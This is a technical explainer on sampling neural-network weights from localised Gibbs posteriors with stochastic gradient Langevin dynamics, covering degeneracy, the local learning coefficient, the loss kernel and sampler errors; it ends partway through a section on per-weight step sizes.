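# Sampling low-loss weights around a trained network with localised Gibbs posteriors

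## What a localised Gibbs posterior is and why one samples around a trained network

A localised Gibbs posterior is a probability distribution over a neural network's weights. Its density is high at weights that fit the training data well and lie close to a chosen set of weights, usually those produced by training. Interpretability researchers, who study what trained networks have learned and how they compute it, sample weights from this distribution, run the network with each sample and record how its errors change. They use these records to estimate how freely the weights can move without increasing the errors, which inputs the network treats alike and which training examples influenced it.

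The mathematics comes from Bayesian statistics, but most people who use it this way are not doing Bayesian inference. They have a network trained in the usual way, and they want facts about it that would still hold if its weights changed without raising the loss much.

### One weight vector among many

Training adjusts a long list of numbers, the weights, until a loss becomes small. Write w for that list, a vector with d entries, and ℓ(z; w) for the loss on a single example z, such as the squared error of a prediction. The empirical loss is the mean over the n training examples:

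L_n(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(zᵢ; w)

The trained solution, w*, is the weight vector at which training stopped. Most interpretability methods examine the network only at w*, through the sizes of its weights, its internal activations or its gradients. But Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) explain in *The Loss Kernel* that many other weight vectors compute the same function or reach the same loss, so a property of w* may be arbitrary and have no bearing on what the network does.

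The easiest example involves the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. If a unit has an incoming weight of 3 and an outgoing weight of 4, an input of 1 becomes 3 and contributes 12 to the output. If the incoming weight is doubled to 6 and the outgoing weight halved to 2, the same input becomes 6 and still contributes 12. This works for every input, because doubling a positive number before the ReLU doubles the result, and a negative number still gives zero. It also works for any positive factor α in place of 2, so the network's behaviour stays the same along a continuous curve of weight vectors through w*. If the unit has a bias, the bias scales with the incoming weights.

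Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, worked out how rescaling changes the derivatives of the loss. Doubling the incoming weights and halving the outgoing ones halves the gradient for the incoming weights and doubles it for the outgoing ones. In the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves around a point, entries for pairs of incoming weights fall to a quarter and entries for pairs of outgoing weights quadruple. With a suitable scaling factor α, they could make the Hessian's largest eigenvalue arbitrarily large without changing the network's predictions. They were arguing against the popular idea that a "flat" minimum, one with low curvature, generalises better. *Flatness is a False Friend* (2020) adds that critics of Hessian measures seldom mention that the same objection applies to the gradient.

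Rescaling also illustrates degeneracy. Suppose the whole network is the single unit above, with incoming weight a and outgoing weight b, and the only training example has input 1 and target 12. With half the squared error as the loss, L = ½(ab − 12)². At (a, b) = (3, 4), the Hessian has eigenvalues 25 and 0. At (6, 2), where the network computes the same function, the eigenvalues are 40 and 0. At each point, the zero eigenvalue corresponds to the direction tangent to the rescaling curve, and a small step in that direction leaves the loss unchanged to second order. A solution with such a direction is called degenerate, or singular.

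The valley curves, so a straight line in that direction from (3, 4) soon leaves it, although the Hessian alone would suggest that the loss stays constant. At (6, 0) the unit outputs zero and the loss is 72. We therefore want to know the low-loss set, meaning all weights whose loss exceeds that of w* by less than some tolerance ε, and the Hessian does not describe this set near a degenerate solution. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) uses a more extreme example, the loss w₁²w₂⁴, whose Hessian at the origin is zero in every entry although the loss rises as soon as both weights move away from zero. Real networks also have a good deal of degeneracy. *Flatness is a False Friend* cites several earlier studies that found a large share of zero or near-zero eigenvalues in the Hessians of deep networks.

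### Building the density

One could try to draw weights evenly from the low-loss set near w*. In practice this is hard, since the set sits in a space of thousands or millions of dimensions, and a rule that only answers "inside" or "outside" gives a sampling algorithm nothing to steer by. Adam and colleagues replace the hard boundary with a smooth weighting, the Gibbs factor:

exp(−nβ L_n(w))

The name comes from statistical physics, where the probability of finding a system in a state falls exponentially with the state's energy, and falls more steeply at lower temperatures. Here the loss stands in for energy and β is the inverse temperature. In practice, the important quantity is the product nβ, which multiplies the mean loss. At nβ = 20, the setting that Adam and colleagues chose for the image classifier Inception-v1, weights with a mean loss 0.05 above that of w* receive about 37% of the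 weighting that w* receives, and weights with a mean loss 0.5 above it receive about 0.005%. Raising nβ has roughly the same effect as lowering the tolerance ε. The logarithm of the weighting factor is the loss times a constant, so Langevin sampling can use the gradient that training already computes.

The Gibbs factor alone is not enough to define a distribution. Dinh and colleagues proved that in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the connected low-loss region around any minimum has infinite volume, provided neither layer's weights are all zero. They start with a small box of low-loss weights around the minimum. Rescaling by α moves the box without changing any loss inside it. If the two layers have the same number of weights, the box keeps its volume, and a large enough α moves it clear of its old position. Repeating this gives infinitely many separate boxes of equal volume. If the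 layers differ in size, rescaling can make the volume of a single box arbitrarily large. The Gibbs factor stays above a fixed positive value throughout this region, so its integral is infinite and it cannot be normalised.

Multiplying by a Gaussian centred at w* cures this, and it yields the localised Gibbs posterior:

p(w) ∝ exp(−nβ L_n(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

The sign ∝ means "equal up to a constant factor", and samplers do not need to know the constant. The localisation strength γ controls how fast the density falls with distance from w*. The Gaussian is centred at w* because the loss landscape may hold many low-loss regions, and the user wants to learn about the one that training found. A Gaussian centred at zero would also have made the integral finite. Lau and colleagues reached the same formula from a theory that requires an integral over a small ball around w*. They replaced the ball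 with a Gaussian, which is a softer constraint, because confining a sampler to a ball is awkward.

Where the loss is close to quadratic, the density has variance 1/(nβh + γ) in a direction with curvature h. The nβh term comes from the loss and γ comes from the Gaussian. For the one-unit network at (3, 4), with nβ = 20 and γ = 100, the standard deviation is about 0.04 across the valley, where h = 25, and 0.1 along it, where h = 0. The spread across the valley is therefore limited mostly by the loss, while the spread along it is limited only by the Gaussian.

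The Gaussian measures distance in raw weights, so it reintroduces some of the arbitrariness. The point (6, 2) computes the same function as (3, 4) but lies about 3.6 units away, so at γ = 1 the Gaussian factor there is about 0.15% of its peak, and a posterior centred on (6, 2) would have a different shape from one centred on (3, 4). Some quantities avoid this problem in the limit where the tolerance goes to zero. Lau and colleagues prove that one of them, the local learning coefficient (defined below), does not change under any smooth and invertible change of weights, and they stress that the proof depends on that limit. They also tested it on a small ReLU network, rescaling two adjacent layers by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude, and their estimates stayed constant up to statistical error. To make the sampling feasible, they set each layer's step size by hand to match the known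 rescaling. For a network from an ordinary training run, nobody knows the right correction in advance, so the sampler has to adapt its step sizes as it runs.

### In what sense it is a posterior

In Bayesian statistics, a prior is a distribution that expresses how plausible each parameter value is before seeing the data, and a posterior is the distribution after taking the data into account. Bayes' rule obtains the posterior by multiplying the prior by the likelihood, which is the probability the model assigns to the data. If the loss on an example is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to it, as with the cross-entropy loss of classifiers and language models, then exp(−n L_n(w)) is the likelihood of the training set. The localised density at β = 1 is then an ordinary posterior with a Gaussian prior. At other values of β, it is called a tempered posterior.

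Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, argue that someone who cares about a loss but has no believable model of the data may still update a prior by multiplying it by exp(−loss) instead of a likelihood. They derive the exponential form mainly from coherence, the requirement that the result be the same whether two observations arrive together or one after the other.

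That argument requires a prior chosen before seeing the data, however, and the Gaussian around w* is not one, because w* was found by training on the same data. Lau and colleagues note that their procedure uses the training set twice, and report no ill effect in the experiments where they could check against known answers. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) note in *From Global to Local* that the theorems behind the method assume a bounded neighbourhood, whereas a Gaussian extends over the whole weight space.

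Neither point matters much for someone who treats the distribution as an instrument. A second description of it, which Wang and Yang (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*, give for Gibbs posteriors in general, needs no talk of belief. In the localised case, the density p is the distribution ρ that minimises

E_ρ[L_n(w)] + (1/nβ) KL(ρ ‖ N(w*, γ⁻¹I))

where E_ρ is the average over weights drawn from ρ, N(w*, γ⁻¹I) is the Gaussian with centre w* and variance 1/γ in each direction, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. So one begins with a round cloud of random perturbations of w* and reshapes it to lower the average loss, at a charge for every departure from the original cloud. A high nβ makes reshaping cheap.

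### Notation and conversions

Authors write the same density in several ways, and a misreading can put the temperature wrong by a factor of n. Lau and colleagues define L_n as a mean, as above. Adam and colleagues define it as a sum and write the Gibbs factor as exp(−βL_n). The two agree, with the same β:

β Σᵢ ℓ(zᵢ; w) = nβ × (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(zᵢ; w)

In their list of settings, however, Adam and colleagues report nβ, and the formula they quote for the local learning coefficient is correct only for a mean loss. Their values of 20 and 500 therefore multiply the mean. Multiplying the summed loss by 20 would mean sampling at a temperature n times too low. In the statistical literature, Wang and Yang write R_n for the mean loss and ω for β. They call ω the "learning rate", but it is unrelated to an optimiser's learning rate.

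Some authors specify the Gaussian by its variance σ² instead of the localisation strength γ, where γ = 1/σ². Published settings vary widely. Lau and colleagues used γ = 1 for the image classifier ResNet18, a standard deviation of 1 per weight, while Adam and colleagues used γ = 30,000 for a two-layer transformer, a standard deviation of about 0.006. Lau and colleagues also use γ for the radius of the small ball that the Gaussian replaces, and in that usage a larger γ means a looser constraint rather than a tighter one.

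### Where the idea came from

Statisticians used Gibbs posteriors well before anyone applied them to trained networks. Bissiri and colleagues (2016) credit Zhang (2006) and Jiang and Tanner (2008) with studying them earlier, and claim the coherence argument and a principled way to set the weight of the loss against the prior as their own contribution. The earlier work had left that weight as a free parameter.

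The interest in degeneracy comes separately, from Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory. A standard approximation to the integral of a posterior fits a Gaussian at the best parameter, and the resulting formula contains the logarithm of the Hessian's determinant. At a degenerate solution the determinant is zero, so the logarithm is undefined. In work from 2001 onwards and a 2009 book, Watanabe used algebraic geometry to find the correct large-sample formula, in which a number called the learning coefficient replaces half the parameter count. His theory concerns a whole model class and all of its best parameters together.

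Lau and colleagues applied the theory to a single trained solution in a 2023 preprint, published in 2025. They defined a local version of the coefficient and proposed estimating it by sampling from the localised density. Entropy-SGD, an earlier optimiser by Chaudhari and colleagues, uses the same expression but looks for the w* that maximises its integral. Lau and colleagues conjecture that the Gaussian version recovers the same coefficient as the ball version. Their experiments support this, but the paper does not prove it.

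Later work used the samples to compute more than a single number. By 2025 Adam and colleagues were recording the loss on each input separately, and they called the density the "probe distribution". Wang and Yang have since connected the two lines of work from the statistical side, with error bounds that depend on Watanabe's coefficient and apply to Gibbs posteriors under general losses.

### Two quantities to estimate

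As the loss tolerance ε goes to zero, the volume of the low-loss set near w* shrinks roughly as ε^λ, and the exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC) of w*. The loss here is averaged over the whole data distribution, not just the training sample. With d weights, the LLC is d/2 at a non-degenerate minimum and lower at a more degenerate one. The one-unit network has two weights, so d/2 is 1, but its LLC is ½ at both (3, 4) and (6, 2), even though the curvature differs between them.

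The loss kernel is the covariance between the losses on two inputs, taken over weights drawn from the localised posterior. A high value means that the same weight changes tend to raise or lower both losses together, which Adam and colleagues take as evidence that the network handles the two inputs similarly.

The LLC does not depend on nβ or γ, so a choice of these settings can be right or wrong for estimating it, and the recommended value of β from theory is 1/log n. Adam and colleagues do not define a similarly independent value for the loss kernel to estimate, and they leave the matter to future work. A published kernel therefore describes the network at the nβ and γ used to compute it.

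## How the distribution relates to the set of low-loss weights

The theory behind these measurements concerns the set of weights whose loss is within a given tolerance, but a sampler draws from a smooth density that has no tolerance parameter. A short calculation links the two and gives the tolerance that corresponds to a given nβ. In a large network, this tolerance can be much higher than the term "low-loss" suggests.

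### Why a smooth factor replaces the hard threshold

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, work with the hard threshold directly to estimate how much of weight space behaves like a given trained network. They move away from w* in random straight lines and measure the distance r at which either the loss or the divergence from the trained network's outputs first passes a threshold. With d weights, the volume of the region within these distances is proportional to the average of r^d over all directions, and a random sample of directions gives an unbiased estimate of it.

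In practice this estimate is almost always millions of orders of magnitude too small, because the distance to the boundary is raised to the power d. In a network with a million weights, a direction in which the boundary lies 1% farther away contributes about 10^4321 times as much volume. Nearly all the volume therefore lies in rare directions that a sample of ordinary size misses. Scherlis and Belrose improve the estimate by favouring directions in which the cost curves little. However, their method still returns a volume, and recording how losses vary requires a collection of typical low-loss weights.

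A loss threshold also separates weights whose losses hardly differ. *Dataset Complexity Shapes Finite-Distance Loss Geometry in Neural Networks* (2026), which measures the volume of good solutions at a fixed distance from a trained network, replaces a strict count with a continuous weighting for this reason. Under this weighting, every direction contributes, and directions with lower loss contribute more.

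The smooth factor also avoids creating correlations between the losses of tasks that depend on separate weights. Suppose the loss is w₁² + w₂², where w₁ serves one task and w₂ another. The weights with loss at most ε form a disc. If w₁² is close to ε, w₂² must be close to zero, so sampling evenly from the disc gives the two losses a negative covariance, −ε²/48, even though the tasks share no weights. The Gibbs factor is the product of exp(−nβw₁²) and exp(−nβw₂²), so the two weights are independent and the covariance is zero. Adam and colleagues use this factorisation to prove that tasks which depend on separate weights have zero covariance in the loss kernel.

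### From the low-loss set to a Gibbs average

Adam and colleagues justify the swap with a proposition about an arbitrary quantity f(w), such as the loss on one image. Take a loss function L whose minimum is zero, and let g(ε) be the integral of f over the low-loss set:

g(ε) = ∫_{L(w)<ε} f(w) dw

The average of f under the Gibbs density is

E[f] = (1/Z) ∫ f(w) exp(−nβ L(w)) dw

where Z is the constant that makes the density integrate to one. If the minimum is not zero, one can measure losses from it, since a constant added to L cancels between the integral and Z.

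The proof sorts the weights by their loss. The weights with losses between ε and ε + dε form a thin shell, which contributes g′(ε) dε to the integral of f. All of them have nearly the same Gibbs factor, exp(−nβε), so

E[f] = (1/Z) ∫₀^∞ exp(−nβε) g′(ε) dε

This turns an integral over perhaps a million weights into an integral over one number. Apart from the factor 1/Z, the right-hand side is the Laplace transform of g′, an operation that turns a function of ε into a function of nβ by integrating it against a decaying exponential. Integration by parts replaces g′ with g and introduces a factor nβ:

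E[f] = (nβ/Z) ∫₀^∞ exp(−nβε) g(ε) dε

The boundary term g(0) drops out because it is an integral over the exact minima, which have zero volume if L is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. ReLU networks do not have analytic losses, and a unit that outputs zero on every input can leave a whole region of weights at the minimum. The formula holds for them all the same, because

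exp(−nβL) = nβ ∫_L^∞ exp(−nβε) dε

Substituting this identity into E[f] and exchanging the order of integration gives the same result without the analytic assumption. The identity also means that the Gibbs factor of w is the probability that the loss of w falls below a tolerance drawn at random from an exponential distribution with mean 1/(nβ), so the smooth weighting is a mixture of hard thresholds on the loss.

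When f = 1, g(ε) is the volume V(ε) of the low-loss set, and the formula becomes Z = nβ ∫₀^∞ exp(−nβε) V(ε) dε. For a single weight with loss w², the low-loss set is the interval from −√ε to √ε, so V(ε) = 2√ε and the formula gives Z = √(π/(nβ)), which is the area under exp(−nβw²). Dividing the formula for a general f by the formula for Z shows that E[f] takes the plain average of f over the low-loss set at each tolerance ε, then averages these values over all tolerances in proportion to exp(−nβε) V(ε).

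### Limits of the argument

Laplace transforms are invertible, so Adam and colleagues infer that the family of Gibbs averages contains the same information as the family of low-loss integrals. However, recovering the integrals requires averages at a whole range of temperatures, and in practice people sample at one. Very different landscapes can have the same average at a single temperature. For example, at nβ = 100, the mean excess loss is 0.01 both for the bowl w₁² + w₂² and for a landscape in which 99% of draws have no excess loss and 1% lie on an enormous plateau with an excess of 1. At nβ = 50, the mean for the bowl rises to 0.02, while in the other landscape almost every draw lands on the plateau and the mean is close to 1.

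Even with samples at many temperatures, recovering the fine detail in g would magnify the sampling error, because the transform smooths that detail out. Researchers who want the full curve use other samplers. *Density of states in neural networks* (Mele, Menichetti and colleagues, 2024) used the Wang–Landau algorithm, a method from statistical physics, to estimate how many weight settings produce each loss value. The study covered networks whose weights take only two values, and it sampled the whole weight space rather than the region around one solution.

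The proposition also concerns the Gibbs factor alone, without the Gaussian that keeps draws near w*. The same proof works with the Gaussian included if each weight vector counts in proportion to exp(−(γ/2)‖w − w*‖²), which makes V(ε) a Gaussian-weighted volume. This weighting also keeps the volume finite. Scherlis and Belrose found infinite unweighted volumes with a dataset of handwritten digits, where several pixels are never used in the validation images and the weights on those pixels can grow indefinitely without raising the loss. They weight the volume by the distribution from which the network's initial weights were drawn. Their result is a probability under that distribution, whereas the Gaussian-weighted volume in the localised posterior depends on the user's choice of γ.

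The remaining difficulty is that w* is rarely an exact minimum. The proposition measures losses relative to the minimum of L, and the theory of the LLC requires w* to be a local minimum of the population loss, which is the loss averaged over the whole data distribution. In *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, Chen and Murfet (2025) do not expect commonly studied networks, particularly language models, to meet this requirement, and they find it surprising that LLC estimation works at all.

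Some researchers suggest that the sampler is insensitive to fine structure in the data. They decompose a distribution of text into patterns called modes and delete the weakest. The trained solution may be a minimum of the loss on the remaining patterns, which the network has learned, even if it is not a minimum of the full loss. They prove that if the deletion barely changes the model's average gradients and losses, the LLC estimates for the full and reduced distributions differ by a bounded amount. The bound increases with nβ, so a colder distribution can pick up rarer patterns.

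The proof requires γ to exceed nβM, where M is an upper bound on the curvature of the loss. Chen and Murfet used nβ = 10 and γ = 300 for Pythia-6.9B, a language model with 6.9 billion weights, so M would have to be below 30. They found no curvature measurements for large transformers, but for comparison they cite a value of about 150 for a ResNet with 270,000 weights. Requiring γ to exceed nβM also means that the Gaussian confines the draws more tightly than the loss does in every direction, so the theorem applies where the loss has the least effect on the distribution. Chen and Murfet acknowledge that they have not completely resolved the question.

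### How fast the low-loss set shrinks

The behaviour of V(ε) at small tolerances determines the Gibbs average at low temperatures. Watanabe discovered the general form, and Lau and colleagues state it for a ball around a local minimum w* of the population loss:

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1)

Here λ is the LLC, which is always rational, m is a positive integer called the multiplicity, and c is a constant. When m = 1, the volume is proportional to the tolerance raised to the power λ. Halving the tolerance then divides the volume by 2^λ, so it takes λ more bits to specify the smaller set.

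For the quadratic loss w₁² + … + w_d², the low-loss set is a ball of radius √ε. Its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2 and m = 1. If the loss is 100 times as steep in one direction, the ball becomes an ellipsoid that is a tenth as wide in that direction, which changes c but not λ. According to Hitchcock and Hoogland, c is proportional to |det H|^(−1/2), where H is the Hessian. This expression is infinite at a degenerate minimum, so the volume formula for quadratic losses does not apply there.

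A single weight with loss w⁴ is the simplest degenerate case. The condition w⁴ < ε means |w| < ε^(1/4), so V(ε) = 2ε^(1/4) and λ = 1/4. At ε = 0.0001, the low-loss interval has length 0.2, compared with 0.02 for the loss w².

When the loss is a sum of terms in separate weights, their exponents add, so w₁² + w₂⁴ has λ = 3/4. Products need more care. For the loss w₁²w₂² on the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, the low-loss set is a cross along the two axes, with arms that widen towards the centre. Its area is

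V(ε) = 4√ε + 2√ε (−log ε)

The second term dominates as ε goes to zero, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

A quicker way to find λ and m is to integrate the excess loss raised to a power z and extend the result to negative z. The largest z at which the result becomes infinite is −λ. Lau and colleagues and Wang and Yang both use this procedure as a formal definition. For w₁²w₂², integrating over weights between 0 and 1 gives 1/(2z + 1)². This is infinite at z = −1/2, so λ = 1/2, and the square in the denominator gives m = 2. For w₁²w₂⁴, the integral is 1/((2z + 1)(4z + 1)), which is infinite at −1/2 and −1/4. The larger value is −1/4, so λ = 1/4, and m = 1 because the factor 4z + 1 appears only once.

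These exponents hold in the limit of small ε, whereas a sampler works at a finite tolerance. For w₁²w₂², λ = 0.5, but the slope of log V(ε) against log ε is 0.35 at ε = 0.01, 0.41 at ε = 0.0001 and only 0.45 at ε = 10⁻⁸. Scherlis and Belrose therefore treat the slope as a function of the tolerance, and are interested in the volume at all tolerances.

The Gaussian never reaches zero, so distant minima still affect the limit. An example is the loss w²(w − 3)⁴, with w* = 0 and γ = 10. The minimum at 3 is more degenerate, with λ = 1/4 against 1/2 at w*, so its part of the low-loss set shrinks more slowly as the tolerance falls and eventually dominates. But the Gaussian factor at 3 is e^−45, so this happens only at tolerances below about 10⁻⁷⁵. The theory's conditions, as Hitchcock and Hoogland list them, require that no equally good point in the neighbourhood is more degenerate. The Gaussian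 does not enforce that condition, though this has no practical effect in the example.

### Where the samples lie

Combining the volume law with the Gibbs factor gives the losses that one should expect from the draws. If m = 1 and the power law holds over the relevant range, the probability density of the excess loss is proportional to ε^(λ−1) exp(−nβε). This is a gamma distribution, with mean and standard deviation

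mean = λ/(nβ), standard deviation = √λ/(nβ)

Weight space has more volume at higher losses, but the Gibbs factor decreases as the loss rises. These effects balance at a loss near λ/(nβ), so sampling at nβ corresponds to a tolerance of about that size. The value of λ can be very large.

For a network with 1,000,000 weights and a million training examples, the recommended β = 1/log n gives nβ = 72,382, which looks like a very low temperature. If w* were a non-degenerate minimum of an exactly quadratic loss, λ would be 500,000, and the draws would still have a mean excess loss of 6.9, with a standard deviation of about 0.01. A classifier that assigns equal probability to each of 1,000 classes has a cross-entropy loss of 6.9. The chance of a draw with half that excess or less would be roughly 1 in 10^42,000, so in practice no sample would have low loss.

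The density is nonetheless highest at w*. The density at a typical draw is e^500,000 times lower, but almost all the probability lies at that distance from w* because there is so much more volume there. The hard threshold would have had the same effect. About 99% of weights drawn uniformly from the low-loss set with a tolerance of 6.9 would have an excess loss within 0.001% of the limit.

Degeneracy can lower the losses of the draws. If the same network had λ = 1,000, the mean excess loss at the same nβ would be 0.014, with a standard deviation of 0.0004. The draws would still be spread away from w*, but one could reasonably call them low-loss weights. That description requires λ/(nβ), not just 1/(nβ), to be small compared with the differences in loss that matter to the user. At this scale, imperfect training also noticeably affects how the draws compare with w*. If w* were 0.01 above the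 bottom of its basin, the draws would average 0.004 above w* instead of 0.014, and if the gap exceeded 0.014, their average loss would be lower than that of w*.

Experiments on language models often use a much smaller nβ. The standard LLC estimate is nβ times the mean excess loss, so dividing a published estimate by nβ recovers that excess. At nβ = 10, which Chen and Murfet report for Pythia-6.9B, an estimate of only 10 would mean that the draws' average loss was 1 higher than the loss at w*. If the loss is the cross-entropy per token, such draws typically give the correct next token about 37% of the probability that the trained network gives it. A strong Gaussian can keep the excess loss below λ/(nβ), but this biases the LLC estimate.

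The narrow spread of losses limits what we can learn from sampling at one temperature. In principle, dividing a histogram of the sampled losses by exp(−nβε) recovers the shape of V(ε), but only at losses that the draws reach. In the quadratic example, nearly all the draws have losses in a band about 0.04 wide around 6.9, so the histogram gives no information about weights whose loss is close to that of w*.

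The same nβ can also correspond to different tolerances in different networks, which complicates comparisons between them. At nβ = 72,382, draws around a training checkpoint with λ = 1,000 have losses about 0.014 above the checkpoint's own, while draws around a later checkpoint with λ = 5,000 have losses about 0.069 above that checkpoint's. A difference between the two checkpoints' loss kernels could reflect the change in tolerance as well as a change in what the network has learned.

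## Drawing the samples with Langevin dynamics

It isn't practical to draw independent samples directly from the localised posterior over millions of weights, so samplers walk through weight space in small random steps. The steps are designed so that the walk spends time in each region in proportion to its probability. Langevin dynamics is a walk of this kind. It comes from the physics of a particle in a fluid, where a force pushes the particle downhill while collisions move it randomly. In 1981, Parisi proposed simulating it in discrete steps as a sampling method. In 2011, Welling and Teh introduced stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which replaces the exact gradient with an estimate from a minibatch, a small random subset of the training examples. For the localised posterior, SGLD amounts to ordinary minibatch training with added random noise and a pull back towards w*.

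### The procedure

1. Load the trained weights w* and keep an unchanged copy of them. The chain starts at w = w*.
2. Draw a minibatch of m training examples, compute the mean gradient of their losses at the current w, and multiply it by nβ.
3. Add the pull towards w*, which is γ(w − w*).
4. Move w against this sum by half the step size, then add independent Gaussian noise to every weight.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a burn-in period and discard these weights.
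6. Continue for as many draws as needed. At each retained draw, record the losses of interest.
7. Run several more chains from w*, each with its own minibatches and noise, and pool their draws.

### The update

Steps 2 to 4 make up the SGLD update:

w_{t+1} = w_t − (ε/2) [ nβ g_t + γ(w_t − w*) ] + √ε ξ_t

Here g_t is the mean gradient over the minibatch, and ξ_t is a vector of independent draws from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. From here on, ε is the step size, as is usual in work on sampling, and no longer the loss tolerance.

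The first term in the brackets lowers the loss. On its own, it would give a step of stochastic gradient descent with learning rate εnβ/2, or 0.0005 for the Inception-v1 settings given below. The second term pulls each weight back in proportion to its distance from w*. The noise has standard deviation √ε, so when ε is small it is much larger than the drift in any single step. The drift still matters because it keeps acting in the same direction, while the noise partly cancels over many steps.

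Suppose a single weight has loss L_n(w) = w², with w* = 0, nβ = 100, γ = 10 and ε = 0.0004. The chain starts at w*, where the gradient and the pull are both zero, so the first step is pure noise with a standard deviation of √0.0004 = 0.02. If the chain later reaches w = 0.1, the gradient is 2w = 0.2, which multiplied by nβ is 20, and the pull is 10 × 0.1 = 1. Half the step size times the sum of 20 and 1 is 0.0002 × 21 = 0.0042. If the random number is 0.5, the noise adds 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01, and the new weight is 0.1 − 0.0042 + 0.01 = 0.1058.

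Each step therefore removes 4.2% of the displacement from w* and adds noise. The two effects balance when the draws have a standard deviation of about 0.07, which matches the variance 1/(nβh + γ) given earlier, with curvature h = 2. The chain's positions stay correlated over roughly 2/(ε(nβh + γ)) steps, or 24 in this example.

This memory is why the chain needs a burn-in. The chain starts near the bottom of a valley, whereas in most applications of sampling it starts somewhere improbable and moves to better regions. The loss therefore rises during burn-in, and including the early draws makes the average loss too low. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) recommends adding steps until the loss stops rising, and warns that even a long, slow upward slope can mean a serious underestimate of the LLC.

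Anyone who copies the update from a paper should check it first. Equation 10 of *The Loss Kernel* (Adam and colleagues) omits β, so it multiplies the mean gradient by n alone. ImageNet has roughly 1.28 million training images, and the paper's settings table gives nβ as 20, so code that followed the printed equation would sample at a temperature about 64,000 times too low. Furman and Lau include β but print the loss gradient with the wrong sign, which would move the weights towards higher loss. A quick test is to switch off the noise, start a short distance from w* and confirm that the loss falls.

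### Errors from the finite step size

SGLD produces only approximate samples, for two reasons. The first is that it uses the gradient at the start of each step for the whole step, although the gradient changes along the way.

For a quadratic loss, one can calculate the effect exactly. Write k for nβh + γ. Each step multiplies the displacement by 1 − εk/2 and adds noise of variance ε, so the variance v of the draws settles where

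v = (1 − εk/2)² v + ε

Solving for v gives

v = 1 / (k(1 − εk/4))

The correct variance is 1/k, so the variance of the draws is too large by a factor of 1/(1 − εk/4). In the example above, k = 210 and the excess is about 2%. The true LLC is 0.5. The pull towards w* lowers the standard estimate to 0.476, and the step-size error raises it to 0.486.

With ε = 0.01, the same calculation gives an estimate of 1.0, which is twice the true value and above the theoretical maximum of d/2 = 0.5. Yet the chain stays bounded and shows no obvious sign of error. It diverges only when ε reaches 4/210, or about 0.019.

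The direction with the highest curvature limits the step size, while the flattest directions determine how many steps the chain needs. At ε = 5×10⁻⁵, nβ = 20 and γ = 4,000, the quadratic calculation predicts divergence above a curvature of about 3,800. Raising nβ to 72,382 would lower that limit to about 1, so colder distributions need smaller steps. Furman and Lau also found that larger models tend to need smaller steps, and hence more of them, and they advise tuning the settings separately for each model size.

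One way to choose ε is to run short chains at a range of step sizes and plot the estimate against ε. If the step is too small, the chain does not have time to spread out and the estimate is low. If the step is too large, the estimate climbs or the chain diverges. A good step size lies on the plateau between these extremes, preferably near its upper end, where the chain moves fastest.

### Minibatch noise

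The other error comes from estimating the gradient on a minibatch. The estimate is correct on average, but its random error adds to the sampler's own noise in each update, so the draws behave as though the temperature were higher than the user specified.

To see how much this matters, consider one weight. Let s² be the variance, across training examples, of the gradient of a single example's loss with respect to that weight. A mean over m examples has variance s²/m, provided that m is much smaller than n. The update multiplies the gradient by εnβ/2, so the minibatch contributes noise of variance

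(εnβ/2)² × s²/m = ε²(nβ)²s²/(4m)

The injected noise has variance ε. Dividing one by the other gives the ratio

r = ε(nβ)²s²/(4m)

For nβ = 30, ε = 5×10⁻⁵ and m = 1,024, the ratio is about 10⁻⁵ s², so the minibatch noise is negligible unless the per-example gradients are enormous. For nβ = 72,382, the theoretical value for a million examples, with m = 500 and an illustrative step size of 10⁻⁷, the ratio is about 0.26 s². For a weight with s² = 1, the variance of the draws is then 26% too large. A weight with s² = 10 would receive more minibatch noise than injected noise.

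Halving the step size halves the ratio but doubles the number of steps needed to move the same distance through weight space. Doubling the batch size also halves the ratio but doubles the computation per step, so the two changes require about the same total gradient computation. A smaller step also reduces the finite-step error, whereas a larger batch makes better use of parallel hardware.

The ratio contains s², which most users have not measured, but a rough rule avoids the need for it. When the loss is a negative log-likelihood and the model fits the data distribution exactly, the variance of the per-example gradient in any direction equals the curvature h in that direction. Substituting h for s² gives r = (εnβh) × nβ/(4m). A stable chain needs εnβh to be below 4, so r is always less than nβ/m. The minibatch noise therefore stays below the injected noise in every direction as long as nβ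 is smaller than the batch size. Real networks do not fit the data distribution exactly, so this is only a guide. It suggests little danger at nβ = 20 with batches of 256, where the bound on r is about 0.08, but at nβ = 72,382 with batches of 500 it allows r to be as high as about 145.

The Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA), an older method, avoids both errors. It proposes a Langevin step using the full gradient, then accepts or rejects it with a probability that corrects for the finite step. Both operations require a pass through the whole training set. Furman and Lau compared MALA with SGLD on a small ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 units, using between 100 and 100,000 training examples and SGLD batches of 32. The two methods gave nearly identical LLC estimates at every dataset size, and SGLD was much faster on the larger datasets.

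This is good evidence that the finite step did little harm at their step size of 10⁻⁵, but weaker evidence about minibatch noise. At their largest dataset the ratio is about 5.9 s². However, s² is small near w* because they generated the labels from the network itself at w*, without adding noise. Every example's loss is therefore at its minimum at w*, and every per-example gradient there is zero. A language model has large per-example gradients even at the end of training, because no model can predict text perfectly.

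### Adapting the step to each weight

Weights with steep losses need small steps, and if every weight used the same small step size, the others would barely move. Preconditioning gives each weight its own step size. This leaves the target distribution unchanged, because in the quadratic calculation the variance is close to 1/k for any small ε. The drift and the noise must use the same step size for each weight, because rescaling only the drift would change the distribution.

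Li and colleagues proposed in 2016 to set these step sizes with RMSProp, a rule from ordinary network training. The sampler keeps a running average v_i of the squared minibatch gradient for each weight i, and divides the base step size by its square root:

v_i ← b v_i + (1 − b) g_i²

ε_i = ε / (√v_i + a)

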